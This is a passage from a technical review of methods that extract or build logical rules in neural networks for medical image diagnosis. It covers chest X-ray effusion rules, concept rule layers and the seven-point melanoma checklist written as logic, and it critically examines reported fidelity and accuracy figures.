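NeSyFOLD also names the filters automatically. It uses images in which people have labelled every pixel, and names each filter after the objects that overlap most with the areas where the filter responds. Such images exist for rooms and streets, but for medical use someone would first have to outline the relevant findings.

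Padalkar and colleagues report that NeSyFOLD achieved higher accuracy and fidelity than ERIC on photographs of scenes, with much smaller rule sets. Because ERIC's code is proprietary, they took its figures from its papers, so the two methods were applied to different networks. NeSyFOLD's networks were pretrained on a large general image collection, whereas those in the original ERIC tests were trained from scratch, which may account for some of the difference in results.

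Layer-by-layer methods try to explain more of the network. REM-D, designed for tables of clinical data, first learns rules that predict the output from the last hidden layer. It then learns rules that predict the conditions in those rules from the layer before and substitutes them in, repeating this until only input features remain. This gives a fuller account of the network than a single tree, but every layer adds another approximation. When Townsend and colleagues extended ERIC backwards from the last layer to five earlier ones, accuracy fell with each layer and the size of the program grew exponentially. *Closing the Neural-Symbolic Cycle* (Ngan, Phelan and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in a layer-wise method for image networks, which worked well near the output but lost too much information over several layers.

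Two methods from 2026 treat the network as a black box and change how the rules are found or selected. Both have been tested on tables of clinical measurements, not on images, but a table of concept scores could be used as input instead.

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) uses an evolutionary search. It starts with 100 rule sets, recombines and randomly alters them over 200 generations, and favours those that match the network's outputs on the most cases. One version also favours rule sets with fewer conditions. On heart-disease records, this reduced the average from 132 conditions to seven, while accuracy barely changed (90.0% and 89.3%). The search can also use the network's outputs on random inputs instead of the original records, but accuracy then dropped to 83.5%. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the network behaves unreliably where it had little training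 data, and that these rules reproduce that behaviour.

The reported results are accuracies, and some of them imply low fidelity. On breast-tumour cases with unusually extreme measurements, the network averaged 75.9% accuracy and the rules 90.9%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 15% of those cases.

The second 2026 method, *From MLPs to Logic* (Alsowail, Ho and Mackie), fits a decision tree to the network's predictions, converts the tree to logical rules and then tries to discard as many rules as possible. For a breast-cancer network, the tree gave 14 rules that together were 89% accurate, against 94% for the network. Removing one rule reduced accuracy to 36%, while removing a group of three others raised it to 92%. The final set had four rules and was also 92% accurate.

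Alsowail and colleagues call the rules whose removal improved accuracy "harmful". These rules do harm diagnosis, but if the network makes the same mistakes, they describe it accurately. Selecting rules by accuracy gradually turns a surrogate for the network into an independent classifier, so fidelity needs checking again after selection.

### Rules for pleural effusion in chest X-rays

Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2024), in *From explanation to intervention*, used ERIC to extract rules from a network that distinguished X-rays with pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) from healthy ones, and let a clinician change the rules. The network was trained on 400 frontal X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection, and validated on 80. Half the images in each set were healthy. The researchers removed images with artefacts or with tubes and other devices that blocked the view, which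 also made it harder for the network to recognise patients by their treatment.

The network was a VGG-16 trained with elite backpropagation, a technique that ties each class to a small number of filters that respond rarely but strongly. Ngan and colleagues chose it because it tends to make filters easier to interpret, so the rules from an ordinary VGG-16 might be less tidy.

To name the filters, they trained a second model to find nine anatomical regions in an X-ray, including the collarbones, the outline of the heart and the hila, where airways and blood vessels enter the lungs. A filter got the name of a region if its response overlapped with that region in more than 70% of the training images. Filters that matched more than two regions, or none, counted as uninterpretable. About 19% of the 512 filters received a name. This share depends heavily on the cut-offs, and was 36% in a later paper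 that used looser cut-offs.

Knowing which region a filter responds to is not enough to tell what its activation indicates, so the researchers also compared each filter's norm with standard measures of image texture. One heart-outline filter, QN, responded more strongly as the texture became more uniform. This fits the "silhouette sign", in which fluid hides the border of the heart. Filters for the upper mediastinum (the space between the lungs, above the heart) and the hila showed the opposite pattern, responding strongly when structures were clearly visible. An active heart-outline filter therefore points towards effusion, while an active upper-mediastinum filter points towards a healthy chest.

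ERIC then produced a tree with at most three conditions per rule. It used five filters: one for the upper mediastinum, one for the heart outline, two for the right collarbone and one that was uninterpretable. An experienced clinician found no meaningful connection between the last three and effusion. The researchers removed them, added a filter for each hilum, which the clinician considered plausible, and refitted the tree. The edited rules include these:

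- If the upper mediastinum is clear and the heart border is not obscured, then healthy.
- If neither the upper mediastinum nor the left hilum is clear, then effusion.
- If the upper mediastinum is not clear, the left hilum is clear and the right hilum is not, then effusion.

They made a third rule set by replacing the heart-outline filter with another filter for the same region, and a fourth from filters that matched no region. In the table, sensitivity is the share of X-rays with effusion that a model classifies as effusion, and specificity is the share of healthy X-rays that it classifies as healthy.

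| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 95.0% | 97.5% | |
| First rule set (two collarbone filters, one uninterpretable) | 93.0% | 96.0% | 98.2% |
| Edited rule set (hilar filters instead) | 93.0% | 96.5% | 97.0% |
| Third rule set (different heart-outline filter) | 92.0% | 97.0% | 96.8% |
| Fourth rule set (filters without a region) | 48.5% | 64.0% | not given |

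The edit lowered fidelity by 1.2 points and barely changed accuracy. It replaced the rules but not the network, so the collarbone filters are still there and may still affect the network's answers. The first three rule sets also scored similarly, so fidelity could not show which filters the network depends on. Filters that respond to the same images can substitute for one another.

The collarbone filters are not necessarily a mistake. Ngan and colleagues note that the collarbone's position may help to determine how the patient was placed for the X-ray. If very ill patients are more often X-rayed lying down, the patient's placement would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the diagnosis in this collection without being a sign of the disease. The study did not test this.

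None of the first three rule sets includes a filter for the costophrenic angles, the sharp lower corners of the lungs. This is surprising because Ngan, d'Avila Garcez and Townsend (2022) name the blunting of these corners as a frequent sign of effusion in *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks*. The network may have learned to detect effusion without this sign, or the region model may have assigned the wrong filters, since it had most difficulty with the costophrenic angles and the hila.

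The 2022 study contains a clearer case of a shortcut. The researchers trained five networks to recognise effusion and five to recognise COVID-19. The effusion rules had an average fidelity of 97.9%. The COVID-19 rules had a higher average fidelity, 99.7%, and their average accuracy of 98.6% matched the networks'. One COVID-19 rule required a certain filter to be inactive. The researchers compared the images that activated this filter most and least, and found that they differed in overall greyness. The COVID-19 images came from one collection and the healthy images from another, so the network had probably learned to recognise the collection. The rules' high fidelity did not show that the network had learned signs of disease, but the short rule set helped the researchers find the filter.

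### Which images the figures describe

Ngan and colleagues (2024) do not specify whether the figures in the table refer to training or validation images, but they probably refer to training images. The validation set has 40 X-rays with effusion, so its sensitivity can change only in steps of 2.5 percentage points, which makes the reported 93.0% impossible. The training set has 200 X-rays in each class, which gives steps of 0.5 points, and every sensitivity and specificity in the table is a multiple of 0.5.

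A 2024 conference paper by Ngan, Phelan and colleagues, *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Distillation into Convolutional Neural Networks*, lists the same network and rule sets, with the same fidelities of 98.2% and 97.0%, under training results, which confirms that the fidelities were measured on training images. The first rule set agreed with the network on 393 of 400 training images and the edited one on 388. The tree learner chose from hundreds of filters to match the network's answers on these same images, so agreement on new images is likely to be lower.

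The conference paper also reports accuracy on the 80 validation images and adds a second network trained on a different set of 400 X-rays.

| Model | Training accuracy | Training fidelity | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 96.2% | | 92.5% |
| First rule set | 94.5% | 98.2% | 92.5% |
| Edited rule set | 94.8% | 97.0% | 93.8% |
| Second network | 96.8% | | 91.3% |
| Its rule set, unedited | 95.0% | 97.3% | 86.3% |

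With the edited rules, 75 validation X-rays were classified correctly instead of 74, raising accuracy from 92.5% to 93.8%. Ngan and colleagues describe this as an improvement, but a difference of one X-ray shows only that the edit did no visible harm.

The second network shows that fidelity on training images can overstate fidelity on new ones. Its rules used filters for the trachea and the heart outline, all of which looked clinically relevant, so the clinician changed nothing. The rules matched the network on 97.3% of the training images, slightly more than the edited rules matched the first network. On the 80 validation images, the rules got 69 right and the network 73, so they disagreed on at least four and fidelity was at most 95%. The paper doesn't report validation fidelity for any of the rule sets. It can't be inferred from the equal accuracies for the first network, because the rules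 and the network may have misclassified different images.

### Switching filters off

A rule set shows that some filters are enough to predict the network's answers. To test whether the network itself relies on them, Ngan and colleagues muted filters by replacing their outputs with zeros, then measured the network's accuracy again.

In the 2022 study, muting filters at random had little effect until 60 to 70% of them were off, so the network stores most of its information about effusion redundantly. The 2024 article repeated the test with the named filters. Its baseline is the network's 96.2% accuracy, so these results were also measured on the training images.

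| Filters left on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 96.2% |
| Only the named filters (19%) | 94.3% |
| Only the unnamed filters (81%) | 93.0% |
| Only heart outline, upper mediastinum and both hila | 92.0% |
| Only collarbones and costophrenic angles | 54.8% |

The network's accuracy depends on the four regions in the edited rules. With only the filters for those regions, no more than 11% of the total, it kept most of its accuracy. With only the filters for the collarbones and costophrenic angles, it did little better than guessing. In another test, the researchers muted all unnamed filters together with those for one named region, and accuracy fell by at least 4.5 points for each of the four regions. Muting the unnamed filters alone lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, so at least 2.6 points of each drop are due to the region itself.

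The unnamed filters also carry useful information, which is harder to reconcile with the edited rules. As a whole, they kept the network at 93.0% accuracy. Random selections of them, as large as the named groups, levelled off at about 78%, so the information is spread thinly across them, as Ngan and colleagues acknowledge. Yet Ngan and colleagues discarded an uninterpretable filter as irrelevant, and they suggest that filters without a region learned nothing useful for the task. The rule set made from such filters was only slightly better than chance, but it used just a few, picked because they almost never matched a region. The edited rules therefore describe a part of the network that is sufficient for the task, but they leave out much of the information the intact network can use.

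Muting is also limited because it sets a filter's output to zero, which is not a neutral value. The rules link weak responses from the filters for the upper mediastinum and the hila to effusion, so muting these filters may push the network towards predicting effusion as well as removing information. Replacing a filter's output with its average, or with its output for another image, would separate the two effects better.

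### Training a smaller network on the rules

The edited rules can also be used to train a new network through *distillation*, in which a second network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of a first model, the teacher. The 2023 workshop paper used the edited tree as the teacher and a VGG-16 with an additional narrow layer as the student. With four filters in that layer, the student reached 93.8% accuracy on the training images and 92.5% on the validation images. Using 512 filters instead did not improve accuracy.

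The same paper tried teachers that consisted of a single filter and its threshold:

| Teacher | Teacher, training | Student, training | Student, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited rule set | 94.8% | 93.5% | 93.8% |
| Upper-mediastinum filter only | 91.8% | 90.5% | 92.5% |
| Heart-outline filter only | 89.5% | 89.5% | 91.3% |
| A filter without a region | 55.8% | 54.3% | 55.0% |

A rule with one condition was thus right for 91.8% of the training images, and the other three filters added three percentage points. Telling a clear effusion from a healthy chest seems easy, at least in this selection of images, so the high scores of short rule sets are less impressive and may not carry over to networks that choose between many lung diseases.

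The 2024 conference paper extended distillation by training two students. The first learned only to copy the teacher's answers and reached 94.0% accuracy in training but 87.5% in validation. The second also had to reproduce the response maps of the four filters the clinician had approved. It had the same training accuracy but reached 92.5% in validation, with four more X-rays classified correctly. Each student agreed with its teacher on 99.3% of the training images. The student has 14.7 million adjustable weights, 56.3% fewer than the original network.

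When the researchers ran ERIC on the second student, the rules they extracted differed from the ones it had learned from. The heart outline and the upper mediastinum were still the main filters, but the training had not required the student to combine them in the same way. A clinician who approves a rule set and then has a network trained on it therefore needs to extract the rules again, because the new network may not follow the approved ones.

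The last experiments combined filters from both networks and used the reference diagnoses instead of a teacher's outputs. Replacing the heart-outline filter with one from the second network gave 100% accuracy in training and 93.8% in validation. Adding the second network's trachea filter to the original four gave 100% in training and 90.0% in validation. The two validation results differ by three of 80 X-rays, too few to show whether the trachea filter helps or hurts. All of the effusion results come from selected CheXpert images, and the 2023 paper leaves tests on new kinds of data to future work.

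## Networks that compute their diagnosis through rules

The rules that ERIC and similar programs extract approximate a trained network, and they usually disagree with it on some images. Researchers can avoid this disagreement by building a network that computes its diagnosis from the rules. Such a network contains a *rule layer*, whose units compute AND and OR over binary concepts, so researchers can read the rules from the connections between concepts and units. Several other designs display rules next to a diagnosis, but in some of them the displayed rule only approximates the computation, and in one the final diagnosis does not depend on the rule.

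### Concept Rule Learner

Gao and colleagues call their rule-based network Concept Rule Learner (CRL). CRL predicts the concepts and rounds their scores, then combines the rounded values in two rule layers with 256 units each. The result is a list of rules, each with the value 1 if it applies to the image and 0 otherwise. Each rule has a separate weight for each diagnosis. CRL adds up the weights of the applicable rules for each diagnosis and outputs the one with the highest total.

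Each rule layer contains both AND units and OR units. Let nⱼ be the j-th value from the layer before, and let Wᵢⱼ be 1 if unit i has a connection to that value and 0 if it has none. Then

AND unit i = 1 if nⱼ = 1 for every j with Wᵢⱼ = 1, and 0 otherwise;

OR unit i = 1 if nⱼ = 1 for at least one j with Wᵢⱼ = 1, and 0 otherwise.

The second layer combines the outputs of the first, which allows longer rules. For example, the rule "melanoma if B, or if A and S" uses the concepts atypical pigment network (A), blue-white veil (B) and irregular streaks (S). In the first layer, one AND unit connects to A and S, and another connects only to B. An OR unit in the second layer combines their outputs. When a tree learner extracted this rule from a finished network, the rule had a fidelity of 91.6%. Fidelity doesn't need to be measured in a rule layer, because the network computes its output with the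 rule itself.

AND and OR alone cannot express the absence of a finding, as in "no veil". A layer can express it only if its inputs also include the opposite of each concept, which the published formulas leave out.

### Training units that are either on or off

A connection that either exists or doesn't blocks learning for the same reason that rounding a concept score does. Gao and colleagues therefore train a second, continuous copy of the rule layers, in which each connection has a weight between 0 and 1. Its units are

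AND(n, Wᵢ) = P(∏ⱼ [1 − Wᵢⱼ(1 − nⱼ)]),

OR(n, Wᵢ) = 1 − P(∏ⱼ [1 − Wᵢⱼnⱼ]),

P(x) = 1 / (1 − ln x),

where ∏ⱼ means the product over all inputs. In an AND unit, an input that is present contributes a factor of 1, and an absent one contributes 1 minus its weight. With weights of exactly 0 or 1, the formulas give the same results as ordinary AND and OR.

An AND unit that is learning the rule "A and S" might have weights of 0.9 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.8 for S. For an image with only an atypical network, the factors are 1 for A, 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for B and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for S. Their product is 0.18, and P(0.18) = 1 / (1 + 1.71) = 0.37. The table compares this unit with its discrete version, whose weights are 1, 0 and 1.

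| Concepts present | Discrete output | Continuous product | Continuous output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and S | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A and S | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A | 0 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| none | 0 | 0.018 | 0.20 |

For the image with only an atypical network, raising the weight for S lowers the continuous output but would leave the discrete output at 0. The training procedure can therefore use the change in the continuous output to determine how to adjust that weight.

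The function P is included because products of many factors become extremely small. With 20 absent concepts and weights of 0.5, the product is about one in a million, and changing one weight barely changes it. P converts this product to 0.067 and makes the output several thousand times as sensitive to each weight.

At each training step, the discrete copy produces the diagnosis and the training procedure measures its error. The procedure then adjusts the weights according to how the continuous copy would respond. It minimises

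(diagnosis error) + (concept error) + λ × (size of the connection weights),

where a larger λ leaves fewer connections and therefore simpler rules. The concept predictor and the rule layers train together.

### A rule is one vote

CRL adds up the weights of the rules that apply, so one rule alone does not settle the diagnosis. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a malignant skin lesion for which the network predicted plaque, crust, telangiectasia (small visible blood vessels), yellow colour and erythema (redness). The lesion's total was 1.643 for malignant and −0.532 for benign. The illustration lists five of the network's rules. One combines crust and erythema, with weights of 0.828 for malignant and −0.435 for benign. Another combines erythema and a dome shape, with weights of −0.593 for malignant and 0.654 for benign.

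No combination of the five listed rules adds up to 1.643, so part of the total must come from other rules or from a constant that the network adds. The five rules therefore show only part of the calculation, although the full rule layer represents it exactly. The paper does not report how many rules the trained network contains.

A rule can even have a large weight and never affect a diagnosis. Suppose an invented network has three rules, with positive weights counting towards melanoma, and outputs melanoma if the total is above zero:

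| Rule | Weight |
|---|---|
| blue-white veil | +1.2 |
| atypical network and streaks | +0.9 |
| atypical network absent, or streaks absent | −1.5 |

An image with both an atypical network and streaks has a total of at least 0.9, so the output is melanoma with or without a veil. Any other image has a total of −1.5, or −0.3 if there is a veil, so the output is "not melanoma". The whole network is equivalent to the rule "melanoma if atypical network and streaks". The veil rule has a larger weight than the rule that decides every case, but it changes only the total and never the output.

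To compare such a network with clinical criteria, a researcher must convert the weighted sum into a rule set that gives the diagnosis directly. This is always possible in principle because there are finitely many combinations of concepts, but the result can be long. If a network has ten rules of equal weight and gives the diagnosis when at least five apply, the equivalent formula has 252 alternatives.

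### Results on skin lesions and blood cells

Gao and colleagues tested CRL on two tasks. The first was to separate benign from malignant lesions in skin photographs from the Fitzpatrick17k collection, using the 48 SkinCon concepts mentioned earlier. The second was to sort white blood cells into five types, using 24 annotated attributes such as the shape of the nucleus. Gao and colleagues also applied the models trained on Fitzpatrick17k to the Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) collection, which was not used in training.

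The table compares CRL with other concept-based models. The soft and binary bottlenecks are plain concept bottleneck models without a rule layer. The evidential model also estimates how uncertain each concept is, and the aligned model prioritizes clinically relevant concepts.

| Model | Fitzpatrick17k accuracy | Blood cell accuracy | DDI accuracy | DDI F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft bottleneck | 76.37% | 98.93% | 62.36% | 57.49% |
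| Evidential model | 76.47% | 99.57% | 64.25% | 58.82% |
| Aligned model | 75.93% | 99.14% | 63.13% | 59.66% |
| Binary bottleneck | 73.51% | 98.22% | 63.77% | 56.96% |
| CRL | 75.95% | 98.67% | 73.46% | 63.42% |

On the collections used for training, CRL was within a percentage point of the best model. The comparison does not include an ordinary network without concepts, so it cannot show how much the rules reduce accuracy overall.

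The result on DDI looks much stronger, with CRL's accuracy 9.21 points above the next best. Gao and colleagues attribute this to logical rules that hold across collections, but the gain in F1 was only 3.76 points. DDI is also unbalanced, with 485 benign and 171 malignant lesions (Hu, Lai and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Multi-dimensional Explanation Alignment for Medical Classification*), so a model can gain accuracy just by calling fewer lesions malignant. A program that called every lesion benign would be 73.9% accurate, slightly more than CRL. Its F1, averaged over the two classes, would be only about 43%, so CRL does distinguish the lesions to some extent.

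Gao and colleagues do not report how many malignant lesions each model found. Their accuracy and F1 scores allow a rough estimate if they tested on all 656 images and averaged F1 over the two classes. Both assumptions are consistent with their reported figures.

| Model | Malignant lesions found | Benign lesions recognised | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRL | 40% | 85% | 63% |
| Evidential model | 54% | 68% | 61% |
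| Aligned model | 65% | 63% | 64% |

By these estimates, CRL missed three in five malignant lesions, and its higher accuracy came mostly from recognising more of the benign ones. The averages in the last column are close together. The rules may still have made the network more robust, but a different balance between missed malignant lesions and false alarms could explain most of the gain on DDI.

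It is also unclear how much of CRL's advantage over the binary bottleneck comes from the rule layer. The two models should differ only in that layer, but CRL also predicted concepts more accurately, at 92.8% against 86.4% on Fitzpatrick17k. One conference reviewer of Gao and colleagues' paper noted that it had only one unseen collection, no test of the individual components and no quantitative measure of interpretability. Another asked why the accuracy was high but the F1 score was not.

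The evidence that the rules make clinical sense consists of a few selected examples. Gao and colleagues point out that telangiectasia, ulcers and crusts count towards malignancy, and that a round nucleus and a nucleus that is large relative to the rest of the cell both count towards lymphocytes, one of the five cell types. Both examples agree with textbook descriptions, but nobody scored the full list of rules.

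### Formulas read off after training

Other designs keep a more flexible network between the concepts and the diagnosis, and display a formula for what it does. In *entropy-based logic networks*, which Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, introduced, this part is an ordinary neural network that training pushes to use few concepts. For each class, the first layer computes the relevance of concept j as

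αⱼ = exp(γⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(γₖ/τ),

where γⱼ is the sum of the absolute weights leaving that concept and τ controls how strongly the concepts compete. The network divides each relevance by the largest one and multiplies the concept's score by the result. Training also penalises the entropy of the relevances, which is high when many concepts matter equally.

After training, the method rounds the concept scores and drops concepts with a scaled relevance below 0.5. It then derives a formula from a table of the network's outputs, much as in the example with 1,000 skin images. It adds combinations of concepts to the formula, starting with those that cover the most examples, and stops when adding another no longer improves accuracy on validation data.

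The formula can differ from the network because a concept dropped from the formula still affects the network's diagnosis. Suppose γ is 3 for veil, 2 for streaks and 0.5 for atypical network, with τ = 1. The scaled relevances are 1, 0.37 and 0.08, so the formula mentions only the veil. The network still receives 37% of the streaks score, so it may diagnose two lesions with a veil differently if only one has streaks. Rounding the concept scores loses information in the same way.

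These formulas therefore need a fidelity figure, just like a surrogate, and Barbiero and colleagues measured it on unseen examples from four tasks:

| Task | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| Survival in intensive care (patient records) | 79.11% |
| Democratic or undemocratic country (political indicators) | 90.90% |
| Odd or even handwritten digit | 99.63% |
| Species of bird in a photograph | 99.86% |

None of the tasks involves medical images. Fidelity was lowest on the only medical task, intensive care, where the formula and the network disagreed on about a fifth of cases. The bird result is less impressive than it looks if each of the 200 species was scored separately, because always answering "not this species" would then be right about 99.5% of the time. The formulas also varied between training runs. On the intensive care task, a measure of how often the same concepts reappeared across five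 runs was only 28.75%.

### A new rule for every image

*Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) introduces the *Deep Concept Reasoner* (DCR), which computes its diagnosis by applying a rule that it builds for each image. DCR represents each concept by a score and an embedding, a list of numbers with no individual meanings. For each diagnosis, two small neural networks take the embedding as input. One outputs the concept's role r, which is near 1 if the rule should require the concept to be present and near 0 if the rule should require it to be absent. The other outputs the concept's relevance v, which is near 0 if the rule should leave the concept out.

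The rule then operates on the concept scores c. It uses fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true, AND is the minimum and OR is the maximum:

agreement = min(max(1 − r, c), max(1 − c, r)),

diagnosis score = the minimum over all concepts of max(1 − v, agreement).

An invented melanoma case shows the calculation:

| Concept | Score c | Role r | Relevance v | Agreement | max(1 − v, agreement) |
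|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veil | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Streaks | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Atypical network | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The displayed rule is "melanoma if veil and no streaks", and the melanoma score is the smallest value in the last column, 0.7. Suppose a second image has the same three concept scores but a different embedding for streaks, which raises the role of streaks from 0.2 to 0.9. The rule becomes "melanoma if veil and streaks", and the score drops to 0.3, so the two images get different diagnoses despite having the same findings. Each rule correctly describes how DCR combined the concept scores, but DCR chose between the rules using embeddings that nobody can interpret.

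This flexibility helps accuracy when the embeddings contain more information than the scores. In Barbiero and colleagues' tests, DCR beat interpretable models that used only the scores by up to about 25% in AUC. The flexibility also allows concept leakage.

Barbiero and colleagues describe DCR as a whole by rounding the fuzzy rules from all training images to ordinary logic and joining them with OR. On three artificial tasks with known rules, the rounded rules they list gave a different answer from the fuzzy ones in at most 0.02% of cases. On a harder task, the joined formula may apply one image's rule to another image for which DCR would have produced a different rule. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that such global rules may not match the model's exact reasoning. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, DCR reached 75.05% accuracy on Fitzpatrick17k and 62.23% on DDI, similar to the concept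 models without rules.

### Random pairs of concepts

In *LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025), each logic unit takes two concepts and learns how to combine them. There are 16 possible operations on two true-or-false values, including AND, OR and exclusive OR (exactly one of the two). The unit computes a fuzzy version of all 16, multiplies each by a learned weight and outputs the largest result. As in CRL, a weighted sum of the units' outputs then determines the class.

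Naming a unit after one operation can be misleading. Suppose a unit that combines concepts A and S has a weight of 0.6 for AND, 0.4 for exclusive OR and zero for everything else. It outputs 0.6 if both concepts are present, 0.4 if only one is, and 0 if neither is. The output comes from AND when both are present and from exclusive OR when only one is, so neither name alone describes the unit.

Vemuri and colleagues tested the model on birds, animals, everyday objects, scenes and artificial data, but not on medical images. On birds, it was 81.13% accurate, against 75.20% for a plain concept bottleneck model. When they removed exclusive OR and other complex operations, accuracy fell to 63.32%. On artificial images with known rules, the model recovered the correct formulas.

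Vemuri and colleagues found that choosing the pairs of concepts at random worked as well as learning them, and they used random pairs because this was more efficient. They suggest that the logic units are redundant and that later training adapts to whichever pairs are available. So a displayed rule such as "railing or reading, therefore beach house" may contain those two concepts only because they were paired at random. Another random draw would probably give different rules with similar accuracy. In medicine, a doctor could easily mistake such a pair for a finding about the disease.

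### Rules beside the diagnosis

Med-MICN, a medical model by Hu and colleagues, displays rules that do not produce its final diagnosis. The rules come from a branch modelled on DCR, while the diagnosis comes from a separate classifier that receives features of the whole image and features from the concept part. For a CT scan, the model might display a rule such as "ground-glass opacities and no lobar consolidation, therefore COVID-19", while the classifier's diagnosis depends on other features of the scan.

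Training does not require the two branches to agree. Each learns separately to match the reference diagnosis, whereas a surrogate learns from the network's own predictions. Hu and colleagues do not report fidelity between the branches, so it is unknown how often the displayed rule agrees with the diagnosis. Although it is not evidence for the rules, the classifier's reported accuracy is good. For example, a model trained on part of DDI reached 81.82% on that collection, compared with 77.27% for the same image network without the additions.

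### Exact rules over uncertain concepts

CRL's rules match its computation more closely than the other four designs' rules match theirs, but only for the steps after it predicts the concepts. Suppose that 100 lesions have both an atypical network and streaks, and that the concept predictor detects each finding 80% of the time, independently. The unit for "atypical network and streaks" then switches on for about 64 of them. The unit computes AND correctly every time, but the rule still fails to apply to about 36 lesions that fit its wording.

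CRL's concept predictions on skin photographs are a weak basis for its rules. Their F1 score was 52.39%, compared with 59.44% for the soft bottleneck, although CRL's concept accuracy was slightly higher. If Gao and colleagues averaged F1 over "present" and "absent", a predictor that marked every rare finding absent would score nearly 50%, only slightly below CRL. On blood cells, where the attributes are easier to see, CRL's concept F1 was 90.51%, so the concept names in those rules are more trustworthy.

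On blood cells, the binary bottleneck predicted the attributes with only 64.53% accuracy but identified the cell type with 98.22% accuracy. Its predictions for "round nucleus" and other attributes were often wrong, yet they reliably separated the five cell types, perhaps because they had become a code for the cell type. Rules built on such attributes would match the model's computation exactly, but the attribute names in them would be false. CRL's concept predictor also learns partly from the diagnosis error, and Gao and colleagues do not measure whether its attributes contain such a code.

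### A different network

A hospital cannot understand a classifier it already uses by training a rule-based network on the same images. In the example with 1,000 skin images, a new network might learn the rule "melanoma if B, or if A and S". That rule would describe the new network perfectly, but the old network would give a different answer on 84 of the images. If the new network learned from the reference diagnoses, as CRL does, it might learn a different rule and agree with the old network even less.

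The hospital could replace the old classifier with the new one, but it would then have to validate the new one as a separate system. If it keeps the old classifier, it still needs to extract rules from it and measure their fidelity.

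## Writing diagnostic criteria as logic

To compare a classifier's rules with a guideline, researchers need to write the guideline in the same form, as conditions on concepts that are present or absent. The seven-point checklist for melanoma can be written exactly this way. Other guidelines depend on counts, locations or a doctor's judgement, and someone has to decide how to turn these into true-or-false conditions.

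### The seven-point checklist

Dermatologists use the checklist with a dermatoscope, a magnifier whose lighting shows structures beneath the skin's surface. Giuseppe Argenziano and other dermatologists published it in 1998 as a simpler alternative to judging a lesion's whole pattern. It covers seven findings, listed here roughly as in Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Enhanced 7-Point Checklist for Melanoma Detection Using Clinical Knowledge Graphs*:

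| Finding | Symbol | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | A | 2 |
| Blue-white veil | B | 2 |
| Irregular blood vessels | V | 2 |
| Irregular streaks | S | 1 |
| Irregular pigmentation (dark blotches) | P | 1 |
| Irregular dots or globules | D | 1 |
| Regression structures (areas where the lesion has faded or scarred) | R | 1 |

The first three are the major criteria and the other four are the minor criteria. The developers chose the points according to how strongly each finding was associated with melanoma in 57 melanomas and 139 other atypical lesions. A score of 3 or more means suspected melanoma. If each symbol is 1 when the finding is present and 0 when it is absent, the condition is

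2(A + B + V) + S + P + D + R ≥ 3.

To write this in disjunctive normal form, one lists the smallest combinations that reach 3:

- Two major criteria score 4, and one alone scores only 2. There are three such pairs: A and B, A and V, B and V.
- One major and one minor criterion score 3. There are 3 × 4 = 12 such pairs.
- Three minor criteria score 3. There are four ways to choose three from four.

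This gives 19 alternatives. The list is complete because a lesion with no major criteria needs at least three minor ones to qualify, a lesion with one major criterion needs at least one minor one, and a lesion with two major criteria already qualifies. No alternative contains another, so none is redundant.

### Why combinations need weights

Seven findings have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, and the checklist counts most of them as suspected melanoma:

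| Major criteria present | Combinations | Score 3 or more | Score below 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 5 | 11 |
| 1 | 48 | 45 | 3 |
| 2 | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 128 | 114 | 14 |

A rule that always answers "melanoma" therefore matches the checklist on 114 of 128 combinations, or 89%. This figure is meaningless for patients because it gives a lesion with all seven findings the same weight as a lesion with none, and ordinary moles have few findings. Criteria agreement is a share of images, so it weights each combination by how often it occurs:

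Σ (share of images with combination c) × (1 if both give the same answer for c, otherwise 0),

where the sum runs over all combinations.

In the classifier with 1,000 skin images, a rule's agreement with the criteria differs between the truth table and the images. The classifier has only three of the seven concepts, atypical network (A), veil (B) and streaks (S), which score 2, 2 and 1 points. A lesion therefore reaches the 3 points needed for melanoma exactly when at least two of them are present. Four of the eight possible combinations meet this condition, so "always melanoma" matches the criteria on half of the truth table. But only 220 of the 1,000 images have one of those four combinations, so "always melanoma" matches the criteria on 22% of images and "always not melanoma" on 78%.

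The shortened checklist is also stricter than the full one. A lesion with a veil and regression structures scores 3 on the full checklist but only 2 on the shortened one, which leaves out regression.

The weights have to come from counts of whole combinations, so published frequencies of single findings are not enough. In the example, A is present in 31% of images, B in 21% and S in 24%. If the three were independent, about 159 images would have at least two of them, but 220 do. *Seborrheic Keratosis‐Like Melanoma* (Venturi, Cedirian and colleagues, 2025) describes 60 melanomas that doctors had suspected of being seborrheic keratosis, a harmless skin growth. Irregular pigmentation was present in 87% of them, atypical network in 50% and a veil in 20%, but these percentages do not determine how many of the 60 would score 3 or more.

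Weights from one clinic may not suit another. In *Dermoscopy of Small Diameter Melanomas with the Diagnostic Feasibility of Selected Algorithms* (2021), a later version of the checklist detected 98% of melanomas larger than 5 mm but only 60% of very small ones.

### Counting lesions by quadrant

Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy as absent, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative, the last of which means that fragile new blood vessels are growing. The *4-2-1 rule* defines the severe stage. It divides the retina into four quadrants and requires at least one of the following, with no signs of the proliferative stage:

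- more than 20 haemorrhages in each of the 4 quadrants;
- venous beading (veins that swell and narrow like a string of beads) in at least 2 quadrants;
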